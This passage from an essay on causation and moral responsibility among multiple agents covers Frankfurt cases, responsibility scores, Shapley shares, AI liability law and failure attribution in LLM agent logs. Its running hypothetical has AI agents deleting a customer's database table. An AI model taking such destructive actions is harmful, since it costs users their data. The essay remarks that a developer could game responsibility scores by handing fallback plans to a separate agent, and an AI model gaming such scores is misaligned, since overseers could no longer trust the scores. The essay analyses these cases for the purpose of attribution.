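This is a serious argument, and anyone who treats the rocks as decisive has to answer it. But the experiment can't show which judgments are the illusions. Northcott acknowledges in a footnote that the results fit the opposite reading equally well, in which people are right about the meteorite and wrong about the other four. He rejects that reading because it doesn't fit any satisfactory wider theory, so his choice depends on his case for the but-for test, not on the ratings.

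The stories may also differ in a relevant way. The largest effect Northcott found, almost 2.5 points, came from switching between causing an outcome and preventing one, and the coupon question asked about enabling. *A question of detail* suggests an explanation for the rest that doesn't involve illusions. A shattering window is a specific event, and the first meteorite made a difference to it. "The ball doesn't reach the moon" and "he wins" describe results that could have come about in many ways, and the first event made no difference to those. So people may be applying the same test to every story, with the outcome described more specifically in some stories than in others. Nobody has tested this explanation on Northcott's five stories.

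The scientific practice he appeals to also partly supports the other side. An engineer testing whether a plant's main pump works will first switch off the standby pump. The engineer is looking for a difference, but under a contingency, as in Halpern and Pearl's definition. Someone deciding what to do next usually needs only the plain but-for test, since it shows that restraining agent A alone would not have saved the customer table. To find out whose command removed the table, and so whose instructions to examine for the mistake, the company needs a test that can identify the cause even when there is a backup.

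## Whether an agent is responsible when another would have done it

Suppose the company shows that A's command removed the customer table. A's developer can still object that B would have removed it three minutes later, so A made no difference. To decide if that excuses anyone, we need to know whether A caused the loss, whether A could have prevented it, and whether anyone deserves blame.

Whether an agent caused an outcome, could have avoided it, and is responsible for it can have different answers. An assassin who shoots while her partner stands ready causes a death that she couldn't have prevented by holding her fire. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer could have prevented the death, though the water killed the swimmer. If you turn on a light in a hotel room and start a short circuit, you caused it and could have avoided it. But Beckers (2023) points out in *Moral Responsibility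 for AI Systems* that you aren't responsible, because you could not have known.

### Frankfurt's hidden intervener

The objection about B relies on an old principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes as the rule that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided. For example, if Kurt steals John's lunch because a bully forced him to, blaming Kurt doesn't seem appropriate.

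Frankfurt (1969) argues in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that the principle is false. He begins with a case in which Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his own decision and acts only from fear, he isn't responsible for the action. But if he acts on his original decision, the threat doesn't seem to excuse him, even though it would have moved him if he had decided otherwise.

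A defender of the principle can reply that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a hidden intervener called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action. If Black saw that Jones was about to decide against it, he would make Jones do it, by hypnosis, a potion or direct control of his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

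Frankfurt's explanation is that whatever makes an action unavoidable usually also produces it. The bully does both with the theft, whereas Black makes Jones's action unavoidable but has no part in producing it. Fischer (2012) describes cases like Jones's as a kind of "preemptive overdetermination" and traces them to John Locke's man who willingly stays in a room without knowing that it is locked. Black is a backup, like the second assassin, and Frankfurt argues that an unused backup can't excuse the person who acted.

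#### How Black knows when to intervene

Cain (2014) reports that philosophers generally regard an objection by Robert Kane and David Widerker as the most pressing problem for examples of this kind. The objection concerns the sign Black relies on. Frankfurt suggests in a footnote that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to choose one option and never when he is about to choose the other.

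If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, then something settled his decision before he made it, and anyone who thinks responsibility requires an undetermined choice will deny that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee his decision, then Jones can give the sign and still decide the other way, so he had an alternative. Either way, the example won't persuade someone who accepted the principle because they hold that view of responsibility.

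The objection is serious for decisions but much weaker for outcomes, because a backup can secure an outcome without predicting anything. If Jones poisons Smith, and Black was waiting to shoot Smith if the poison hadn't killed him by midnight, Jones could not have prevented Smith's death, whatever we believe about free decisions.

A defender of the principle could say that Jones is responsible for poisoning Smith, which he could have avoided, but not for Smith's death. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes responsibility for an action from responsibility for its consequences. But people normally hold someone responsible for both. If Meghan puts salt in Sean's tea, she is responsible for ruining it and for the fact that it is ruined. It is hard to believe that a successful poisoner isn't responsible for the death because a stranger he never knew about had a gun.

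### Active, passive and contributive responsibility

Computer scientists have defined several kinds of responsibility for groups of agents, and the definitions disagree when there is a backup. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, give each agent a plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions, and let all the agents act at the same time at each step. For an outcome that occurred, they define three kinds of responsibility:

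- An agent is actively responsible if its own actions guaranteed the outcome whatever the others did, and the outcome was not inevitable from the start.
- An agent is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome by acting differently while everyone else did the same as before.
- An agent is contributively responsible if it belongs to some group whose actions together guaranteed the outcome, and the actions of the rest of that group did not.

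Passive responsibility is the but-for test, with any alternative plan allowed to replace the agent's actual one. Contributive responsibility, which the paper adapts from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, applies the NESS test to agents.

The table applies all three to simple cases. In the first, two agents send a delete command at the same moment. In the second, which comes from the paper and resembles the earlier NESS example, three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. In the third, also from the paper, two self-driving cars enter a junction together and collide, though either could have waited.

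| Case | Actively responsible | Passively responsible | Contributively responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two delete commands, each enough | Both | Neither | Both |
| Three men push, two needed | Nobody | Nobody | All three |
| Two cars enter, both needed for a crash | Neither | Both | Both |

When each command is enough by itself, neither agent is passively responsible, because the other's command would have caused the loss anyway. Both are actively responsible, since each guaranteed the loss. In the case of the car on the cliff, no one is responsible in either sense, because no man's push was enough by itself and no man could have saved the car by stopping.

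Parker and colleagues prove that if an outcome wasn't inevitable, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. The actions of all the agents together guarantee the outcome. If we remove agents from this group one at a time, the guarantee must disappear at some point, because an outcome that wasn't inevitable isn't guaranteed when no one's actions are held fixed. The agent whose removal ends the guarantee is contributively responsible.

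These notions identify the agents who did enough to produce the outcome, so they still don't show whose action took effect. In the command version of the database case, B connects and sends a delete command at 10:05, which guarantees that the table will be missing whatever A does. B is therefore both actively and contributively responsible for the missing table, although its command deleted nothing.

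#### The excuse is not available in advance

The paper is mainly about how an agent should choose a plan before it knows what the other agents will do. An agent anticipates a kind of responsibility if, for all it knows, it could end up bearing that responsibility.

After the two agents send their delete commands, neither is passively responsible, because the other's command was enough. But before sending its command, each has to allow for the possibility that the other won't send one, in which case its own command would determine whether the deletion happens. Both therefore anticipate passive responsibility. In this setting, anticipated passive responsibility and anticipated contributive responsibility are equivalent. An agent that says "someone else would have done it" is using information it didn't have when it acted.

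Parker and colleagues also consider agents who share a goal but can't communicate. They prove that the group will reach the goal if some combination of plans could reach it and every agent chooses a plan under which it doesn't anticipate passive responsibility for failure. Such plans don't always exist. For example, if two players must choose the same side of a coin without talking, either choice might turn out to be wrong.

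#### When chance is involved

The guarantee in the definition of contributive responsibility causes problems when actions have uncertain results. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses a similar definition and describes two self-driving cars approaching a junction in snow. If a car brakes, its chance of failing to stop is 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. They crash only if neither stops.

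Suppose the first car brakes, the second doesn't, and they crash, though their choices together made a crash only 20% likely. No group's choices guaranteed the crash, so under the yes-or-no definition nobody is responsible, not even the second car. Mu and Najib also define a degree of responsibility based on how much each agent's choice raised the probability of the crash, which avoids this result. Language-model agents make partly random choices, so under a definition that requires a guarantee, they would often not be responsible either.

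### Causing an outcome and having the power to stop it

*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) describes two traditions. Researchers who use causal models hold an agent responsible for an outcome if the agent caused it. Researchers who use games hold a group responsible if it had a strategy to prevent the outcome. Unlike a fixed plan, a strategy can depend on what others have done.

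*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) defines two kinds of responsibility in games. A group is causally responsible if it could have avoided the outcome by using a different strategy, given the others' actual strategies. It is strategically responsible if, at some point during play, it had a strategy that was certain to avoid the outcome given what it knew. In both cases, the group must have no unnecessary members.

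A firing squad example shows the difference between causal and strategic responsibility. Ten marksmen are about to shoot a prisoner. They know that exactly one rifle has a live bullet, but not which one. If they all shoot, the marksman with the live bullet is causally responsible by himself, since the prisoner would have lived if that marksman had not fired. But he couldn't have known that his rifle had the live bullet. Only all ten together knew how to keep the prisoner alive, so only the whole group is strategically responsible.

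In the coin game, too, if one player chooses heads and the other tails, each could have avoided the mismatch, but neither knew how. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) offers a stricter version of passive responsibility for such cases. It counts an alternative only if that alternative dominates what the agent did, meaning roughly that it was never worse at avoiding the outcome and sometimes better. Tails doesn't dominate heads in the coin game, so the player who chose heads has an excuse. The car that could have braked in the snow has no excuse, because braking could only have made a crash less likely.

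#### A dispute over Billy

Baier and colleagues prove that their definition of causal responsibility corresponds exactly to the but-for test, so it has the same problem with Suzy and Billy: only the two of them together could have saved the bottle. They accept this result and hold both equally responsible. They reject the supposition in Halpern's modified definition that Billy's rock doesn't hit, because a rock isn't an agent and can't choose to miss. They add that if two assassins fire at the same moment, each unaware of the other, we would hold both responsible even if physics determines whose bullet arrives first.

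Beckers judges a similar case differently. In his version, one assassin's bullet kills the victim, who collapses, so the other's bullet misses. He concludes that the slower assassin did not cause the death and isn't responsible for it, although shooting was still blameworthy.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we say what each assassin is responsible for. Both acted equally wrongly, with the same intention and knowledge, but only one killed the victim. Someone judging how dangerous the assassins are may reasonably treat them alike, but a coroner recording who killed the victim must distinguish between them.

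The game gives a better result in the case where a bodyguard's antidote prompts an assassin to add poison. Given the assassin's strategy, the victim survives whatever the bodyguard does, so nobody is causally responsible for the survival. This matches most people's judgment, unlike the Halpern-Pearl result.

#### Requiring both

Karimian's (2025) master's thesis, *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution*, combines the two kinds of responsibility, using the situation calculus but letting agents move simultaneously. The causal part builds on *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2025), which extends the achievement causal chain to joint moves. At each step in the chain, the method replaces as many agents' moves as possible with no-ops while still obtaining the result. When several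 smaller sets of moves would each have been enough, there are several chains. For example, if Suzy and Billy break the bottle at the same moment, one chain contains only her moves and the other only his. If Billy throws after the bottle is broken, his throw is in no chain.

A group is causally responsible if all its members made a real move in the same chain. It has combined responsibility if it is also passively responsible, meaning here that it could have prevented the outcome given the others' strategies.

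In the thesis's main example, the outcome is an attempted murder. Two killers each put half a lethal dose of poison in a drink, a waiter serves it, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing. If the waiter had not served the drink, one of the killers would have.

| Group | Causally responsible | Passively responsible | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The waiter | Yes | No | No |
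| The guard | No | Yes | No |

The results look right, but the definition clears the waiter for the wrong reason. She seems innocent because she didn't know about the poison, while the definition clears her because a killer would have served the drink if she hadn't. Even if she had known everything and served it gladly, she would have been unable to prevent the attempt, so she would still have no combined responsibility. Karimian acknowledges that the definitions leave out what agents know and intend.

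Adding a requirement of prevention also brings back Frankfurt's problem. In the stand-down version of the database case, A deletes the table, and B would have deleted it if A had not. A is causally responsible but couldn't have prevented the loss if B can react. A and B together could have prevented it, but B contributed nothing to the chain, so nobody has combined responsibility for the missing table. When there is a backup, it is better to report separately whether an agent caused the outcome and whether it could have prevented it than to require both.

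### Conditions for an AI system

Beckers proposes a definition of moral responsibility that we could apply to AI systems and that such systems could use when choosing what to do. An agent that performs an action is responsible for an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- Control: the agent had control over the action.
- Causation: the action caused the outcome.
- Knowledge: the agent believed that it could have avoided being responsible by doing something else.

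He treats the control condition as easy for current AI systems to meet, because he counts any action that results from the correct operation of a system's program as under the system's control. When philosophers discuss control in people, they argue about free will.

For causation he uses his Counterfactual NESS definition. One reason is a case from Rosenberg and Glymour's review of Halpern's book. A gang leader orders his obedient followers to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once. Let D be 1 if the leader shoots, X be 1 if a follower does, and Y be 1 if the victim dies:

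- X = D
- Y = X ∨ D

The death depends on the leader's choice, because if he had not shot, nobody would have. Removing only the follower's shot would not prevent the death. Halpern's modified definition therefore makes the leader the only cause, since a joint cause can't include anything superfluous. Rosenberg and Glymour call that verdict morally intolerable. Under counterfactual NESS, the follower's shot is also a cause, because it was enough for the death. If "I was only following orders" excuses the follower, the reason should not be that the follower's shot had no causal role.

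#### Making the harm more likely, or making yourself its cause

Backups make the knowledge condition the hardest to state. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require that the agent failed to minimise the probability of the outcome, while Braham and van Hees require that the agent failed to minimise the probability of causing it. Beckers shows that neither rule is enough.

Two switches control a bomb with three detonators. One detonator works if only the first switch is on, another if only the second is on, and the third whenever the first switch is on. An assassin controls the second switch and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that his partner will turn on the first switch.

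| The assassin's choice | Probability of an explosion | Probability that his choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the switch on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leave it off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose a man and his partner each have a switch, and either switch can set off a bomb. If he turns his on, he causes the explosion only if his partner's is off. If he leaves his off and his partner's is on, his switch activates an extra detonator, so leaving it off counts as a cause of an explosion that would have happened anyway. He can therefore reduce his chance of being a cause by making the explosion certain. If he does this, his partner leaves the other switch off, and the bomb explodes, he is plainly responsible. The probability of the outcome therefore has to matter more than the probability of causing it.

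But suppose an assassin is certain that someone else will shoot if she doesn't. Her shot then doesn't change the probability of death. If the other assassin believes the same, a rule based only on that probability clears them both. Beckers therefore says that an agent meets the knowledge condition if some alternative would, by its own estimate, have done either of these:

- made the outcome less likely;
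- left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

By the second of these, a person who believes the harm will happen anyway is still responsible for choosing to be the one who causes it. Frankfurt's Jones meets the first, because he doesn't know about Black and thinks Smith's death depends on him.

The definition handles backups better than the others in this section, but it depends heavily on what the agent believed. Suppose A thought it was deleting a test copy and never considered that the command might reach the customer table. By A's own estimate, no alternative was safer, so A isn't responsible for the loss even though it caused it. A more careful agent that noticed a small risk and went ahead would be responsible. Beckers introduces the condition as a matter of what the agent should have foreseen, but the formal version uses only what the agent believed,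 so it favours agents that never check. It is also unclear what counts as a language model's beliefs, since its stated estimate of a risk may have little to do with why it acted.

#### The case against holding a system responsible

A more basic objection is that no definition of this kind makes an AI system morally responsible. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, the Stanford Encyclopedia takes being morally responsible to mean being a proper object of attitudes such as praise, resentment and forgiveness. People may get angry at a program that deletes their data, but it is doubtful that the program deserves their anger. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in a 2007 article on autonomous weapons that we can't hold a machine responsible because we can't punish it. We can switch it off or retrain it, but he thought that only something that can suffer can be punished.

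A program's control over what it does is also more doubtful than Beckers allows. We excuse people who act under hypnosis or after brainwashing, partly because someone else put the motive there. A developer chooses how to train a system and can train it again, so when a program works correctly, that may show only that its developer had control. People don't choose their upbringing either, but parents have far less power over a child than developers have to test, copy and rewrite a program.

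Beckers can accept much of this. He treats responsibility as weaker than blame, and he suggests building the concept of responsibility into systems so that they avoid becoming responsible for harm. That use doesn't require anyone to resent a machine. But the word carries a practical risk, because a company that calls its agent responsible may seem to deny its own responsibility.

### Who answers in law

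Courts can't order an AI agent to pay damages, so any damages have to come from the people and companies that make or use it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not negligence.

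The directive makes causation easier to prove in two ways. The court must presume the causal link if the claimant has shown that the product is defective and that the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point in question is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

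These rules help when nobody can reconstruct what an AI system did. They don't settle preemption cases, because the directive doesn't define a causal link. A manufacturer might try to rebut the presumption by showing that another system would have done the same damage, and the court would need a causation test that accounts for backups. The company with the missing customer table couldn't use the directive, because the directive compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. That company would have to rely on its contracts or on ordinary negligence law.

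In the United States, such claims mostly fall under state law. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation, so A's developer could argue that B would have deleted the table anyway.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective design or failure to warn. A claimant would have to show that the defect or missing warning caused the harm, but not that the developer intended what the system did.

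## Dividing responsibility among several agents

If a candidate wins a committee vote 6–5, everyone who voted for the winner is contributively responsible for the result. The same is true if the candidate wins 11–0, although each vote then seems to matter much less. Showing this difference requires a score for each person's responsibility, not just a yes-or-no verdict. A company that has to split the cost of a lost table between two developers needs the same kind of score.

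### Counting the changes needed

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an action's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables we have to change before the outcome depends on the action. A but-for cause scores 1, because k is 0. An action that isn't a cause scores 0.

In the 6–5 vote, any of the six winning voters could have reversed the result by switching sides, so each scores 1. In the 11–0 vote, a voter's switch would change the winner only after five others had switched, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 1,001–0 vote, each would score 1/501.

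These scores don't add up to a fixed total. The winning voters' scores sum to 6 in the close vote and to 11/6 in the unanimous one, so they can't be used to divide a cost. They measure how close each action came to being decisive, which is useful to engineers. Chockler and Halpern note that a component with a score of 1 is critical, and a score of 1/3 means the system can survive any two simultaneous failures.

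The same arithmetic can seem too lenient when applied to people. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) applies the score to teams whose plans fail. If a road upgrade misses its deadline because one crew skipped an essential task, that omission scores 1. If four crews each skipped an essential task, each omission scores only 1/4, though no crew behaved better than the one in the first case.

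Halpern calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition" and shows how it goes wrong when votes come in blocks. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and both can split their votes. If all 11 votes go to the winner, the smaller voter scores 1/2, because that voter becomes decisive if the larger one splits 4–4. The score would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger had 1,000. Halpern suggests counting how many of the possible changes would make a voter decisive. Three of the larger voter's eight other ways of voting would make the smaller voter decisive, which gives the smaller voter a score of 3/8.

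### Suzy's score

Suzy's score depends on the model and on the version of the Halpern-Pearl definition.

| Model and definition | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|
| Three variables, any version | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Five variables, original or updated version | 1 | 0 |
| The same, but Billy can't throw and miss | 1/2 | 0 |
| Five variables, modified version | 1/2 | 0 |

In the three-variable model, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw only if we remove Billy's. That takes one change, so she scores 1/2, as does Billy. The five-variable model also has variables for whose rock hit. If we hold fixed that Billy threw and didn't hit, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw without any changes, so she scores 1. Chockler and Halpern doubt that we should allow a situation in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy throws but misses, since his aim is perfect. If we rule it out, we have to remove his throw instead,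 and her score falls to 1/2.

For the modified version, Alechina and colleagues use a score of 1/k, where k is the number of variables in the cause plus the number held fixed. Suzy's throw is the cause and Billy's failure to hit is held fixed, so she scores 1/2. The voting scores don't change. In the 6–5 case one vote is a cause by itself and scores 1, and in the 11–0 case the smallest joint cause contains six votes, so each scores 1/6.

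A score of 1/2 is hard to justify when only Suzy's rock touched the bottle. If three more children had thrown rocks just behind hers, the modified version would require us to hold fixed that four rocks, including Billy's, did not hit the bottle. Her score would fall to 1/5, even though the extra rocks would have had no effect. Backups no longer excuse her completely, but they still lower her score, and more backups lower it further. Frankfurt refused to excuse Jones because the hidden intervener played no part in what happened. That is an equally good reason not to lower Suzy's score.

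### Blame as expected responsibility

The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. An agent usually has to act without knowing them, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected given its beliefs before acting:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of a situation × degree of responsibility in that situation)

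In the firing squad with one live bullet, the marksman who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. If each thought the bullet was equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose Suzy considers four situations equally likely before she throws.

| Situation | Her degree of responsibility |
|---|---|
| Billy has already broken the bottle | 0 |
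| Both rocks will hit at the same moment | 1/2 |
| Her rock will hit first | 1 |
| Billy won't throw | 1 |

Her degree of blame is the average, 5/8. If we score the third situation as 1/2, because Billy can't miss, it is 1/2.

An agent's degree of blame can be higher or lower than its degree of responsibility. A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had the live bullet has a degree of blame of 1 and a degree of responsibility of 0. If a doctor gives a patient with high blood pressure a drug that kills him, and had no idea that the drug was dangerous, the doctor's degree of responsibility is 1 and degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could reply that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern allow for this by computing blame from the beliefs the doctor should have had. They note that different legal theories have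 used an agent's actual beliefs, the beliefs it should have had, and its beliefs after the event.

This choice matters for the database agent that thought it was deleting a test copy. If we judge the agent by its own beliefs, its blame is zero, which was the weakness of Beckers's knowledge condition. If it could have read the table's name first, we can instead compute its blame from what it would have believed after reading it. Someone still has to decide which checks a careful agent would have made. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner later added a measure of how good or bad each outcome is, and also used it to define what an agent intended (*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, 2018).

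### Sharing out a fixed total

To split a bill, we need scores that add up. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of games in which players cooperate. Imagine adding the agents to a group one at a time, and record how much each one changes the result when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average of its contribution over every possible order of joining. Write v(S) for the result when only the agents in group S act, and n for the number of agents. The value for agent i is then

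φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

*Shapley Revisited* (2025) presents the Shapley value as the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms. In the usual list, the shares add up to the total effect, agents who contribute equally get equal shares, an agent who never changes the result gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in the separate games.

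For the bottle, let v be 1 if it breaks and 0 if it doesn't. Either throw is enough to break it.

| Order of joining | Suzy adds | Billy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Suzy, then Billy | 1 | 0 |
| Billy, then Suzy | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the committee, each winning voter gets 1/6 of the responsibility for the 6–5 result and 1/11 for the 11–0 result. Unlike the scores based on the fewest changes, these shares add up to 1 in both cases.

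#### Why Billy gets half

Billy's share equals Suzy's even though his rock hit nothing. The table shows the order in which we add people to the group, not the order in which the rocks arrived. The calculation uses only four facts: whether the bottle breaks with no throws, with Suzy's alone, with Billy's alone, and with both. Those facts are the same whether Suzy's rock hits first, Billy's does, or they land together. Since the two throws contribute equally to every group, any way of averaging that satisfies the axioms must give them equal shares.

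The calculation therefore needs another fact about what happened. One option is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, as the modified definition does. Billy's throw alone then leaves the bottle intact, so Suzy gets 1 and he gets 0. Another option is to change the outcome to "broken by the time Suzy's rock arrived". Billy's rock would have arrived too late for that, so the shares are again 1 and 0. But this brings back the difficulties of defining an outcome by its timing. For the two delete commands, a log entry showing that B's command removed nothing would supply the missing fact.

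Baier and colleagues accept the equal halves. They apply the Shapley value to their own test, under which a group counts if it contains people who could have avoided the outcome. The shares can be unequal when people react to one another. Suppose three victims of a car accident need first aid, and four bystanders arrive in turn, each able to help one victim. Only the first helps, and at least one victim dies. The fourth would have helped if the third had, so the third could have saved everyone by helping. The second and fourth could have done so only together. The third bystander gets 2/3, the second and fourth get 1/6 each, and the first gets nothing.

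The Shapley value also differs from Chockler and Halpern's score by taking into account more than the smallest combination of changes that would have reversed the result. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) compares a part of a system that appears in only one such combination, of three changes, with a part that appears in hundreds of combinations of four. Chockler and Halpern's score ranks the first part higher, while the Shapley value ranks the second higher. The Shapley ranking seems better for deciding what to repair, since the second part offers many more ways to prevent the failure.

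This approach takes a lot of computation, because ten agents form 1,024 groups and each further agent doubles the number. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the joint behaviour of several agents, samples groups at random instead. Sampling is also the practical option for anyone replaying the runs of AI agents.

### Agents that respond to what they see

When agents act in turn, they can respond to earlier actions, and the standard definitions then identify some odd causes. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study this problem in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. In their setting, several agents act step by step, each sees only part of the situation, and chance affects the results. Each agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action given what the agent knows. The researchers translate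 this setting into a causal model with a variable for what each agent knows at each step.

Triantafyllou and colleagues describe an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water and always does so unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance and therefore leaves it alone at the second. Saving the victim would require preventing him from poisoning the water at both chances, so the but-for test, applied to groups of actions, counts poisoning the water and later not poisoning it as a joint cause. They object that he left the water alone only because he had already poisoned it. They count an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that step in the imagined alternative.

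Another example is a problem for the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the poisoned wine fixed and move the antidote to the wine, the victim lives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. Yet if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. Triantafyllou and colleagues exclude the bodyguard by requiring that the cause and the facts held fixed together contain nothing superfluous. Changing the assassin's action alone saves the victim, so the bodyguard's choice is superfluous.

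Halpern's appeal to normality doesn't help here. Given the assassin's aims, it is abnormal for the poison and antidote to end up in the same drink. If we ignore such situations, even the poisoning is no longer a cause.

Their own definition starts with the smallest set of actions we would have to change or control to prevent the outcome. Within that set, the actions that agents took on information the change would not have affected are the cause, and the rest are background conditions. This works for the assassin who held his fire when he saw his partner shoot. Without her shot he would have seen something different, so his holding fire is a background condition and her shot alone is the cause. The definition doesn't work for Suzy and Billy if they throw without watching each other. Neither throw then depends on information that would have changed, so the two throws count as a joint cause.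 The definition considers only actions, so it ignores the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit.

#### An agent's own fallback plan

Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that the score based on the fewest changes creates a bad incentive, because an agent can lower its score by being ready to try again. They compute an agent's score as m/k, where m is the number of its actions in the cause and k is the number of actions in the cause and the background conditions together. An assassin who would have used only the first chance to poison the water scores 1. The assassin who would have tried again was more determined to kill, but he scores 1/2 because we have to control two of his actions to save the victim.

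They therefore require that an agent can't lower its score by adding actions of its own that would have to be changed. They do this by leaving the agent's own background conditions out of k, so both assassins score 1. They also average over all the causes an agent takes part in, with weights the investigator chooses, instead of using only the highest-scoring one.

The correction covers only the agent's own fallback plans. If a partner would make the second attempt, as with the two assassins, that attempt is still counted, and the assassin who shoots gets a score of 1/2. A developer could therefore lower an agent's responsibility score again by giving its fallback plan to a separate agent.

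#### How much the scores changed

To see how often these problems arise, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a card game called Goofspiel with two teams of two. In each round the players turn over a prize card, everyone plays a card from their hand, and the team with the higher total wins the prize. The researchers simulated 50 games at each of five deck sizes and looked for the plays that caused one team not to win.

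When the two teammates had six cards each, they made 12 plays per game. In at least half of these games, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition counted at least two plays as parts of causes when the player would have had different information in the alternative. The but-for test counted at least three such plays in at least half of the games. Correcting the definitions changed the teammates' scores by up to 50 to 112 percent, depending on the scoring method. These figures add both players' changes in the game with the largest change for each method, so a typical game may have changed much less.

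The experiment shows that the choice of definition can matter a great deal in an ordinary game. It doesn't show that the new definition is right, because the researchers counted anything that violated their own requirements as a mistake. The choice of weights matters too. In a five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw, the researchers found 19 combinations of a cause and an alternative that would have won. One player had the larger score when the researchers counted each cause once, but responsibility shifted towards the teammate as they included more of the alternatives.

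### Shares of a probability

Mu and Najib apply the Shapley value to outcomes that depend on chance. They define v for any group of agents as the probability of the bad outcome if the group keeps its original strategies and everyone else does whatever makes that outcome least likely.

In their snow example, braking fails with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. If neither car brakes, a crash is certain.

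| Cars whose actual choice we keep | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| First only (the second brakes) | 0.6 |
| Second only (the first brakes) | 0.2 |
| Neither (both brake) | 0.12 |

The first car's share is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car's share is larger because its brakes were more likely to work. The shares add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because a 12% risk would have remained even if both cars had braked.

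The shares measure how much the agents' strategies raised the risk, regardless of the outcome. If the first car brakes and the second doesn't, the chance of a crash is 0.2, and the formula gives the first car 0 and the second 0.08. If they do crash, the second car's share is still only 0.08, although only it failed to brake. That may be a fair measure of how reckless its choice was, but it leaves most of the damage unassigned.

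The next table compares Mu and Najib's shares with the other two scores. "Fewest changes" is the score for the modified definition, and "own fallbacks ignored" is the 2022 correction.

| Case | Fewest changes | Own fallbacks ignored | Mu and Najib's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's rock hits first | Suzy 1/2, Billy 0 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| One assassin shoots, her partner holds his fire | 1/2 and 0 | 1/2 and 0 | 1/2 each |
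| A lone assassin would have tried again | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Mu and Najib's method passes the incentive test in the last row because it treats an agent's whole strategy, including fallback plans, as one contribution. For the same reason, it assigns half the responsibility to the partner who never fired. His strategy was to shoot if she didn't, which was enough to guarantee the death.

This result is more reasonable when agents are deciding what to do than when someone is dividing up a past loss. Mu and Najib also let each agent subtract a penalty proportional to its share of responsibility from its expected reward. A penalty for standing by as a backup gives the partner a reason to drop out, and the victim would then survive if the first assassin changed her mind.

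## Finding the responsible step in the logs of AI agents

When a team of language-model agents fails at a task, the developer has to search the log of what the agents wrote to find the step that needs fixing. Researchers call this failure attribution. A log can have more than a hundred steps, and an early error may not show until the final answer.

### A but-for test on one step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a definition that much later work uses. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. We take a failed run, leave everything before step t alone, and replace a mistaken action at step t with a correct one. Call the new run τ′. The mistake is a decisive error if

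Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

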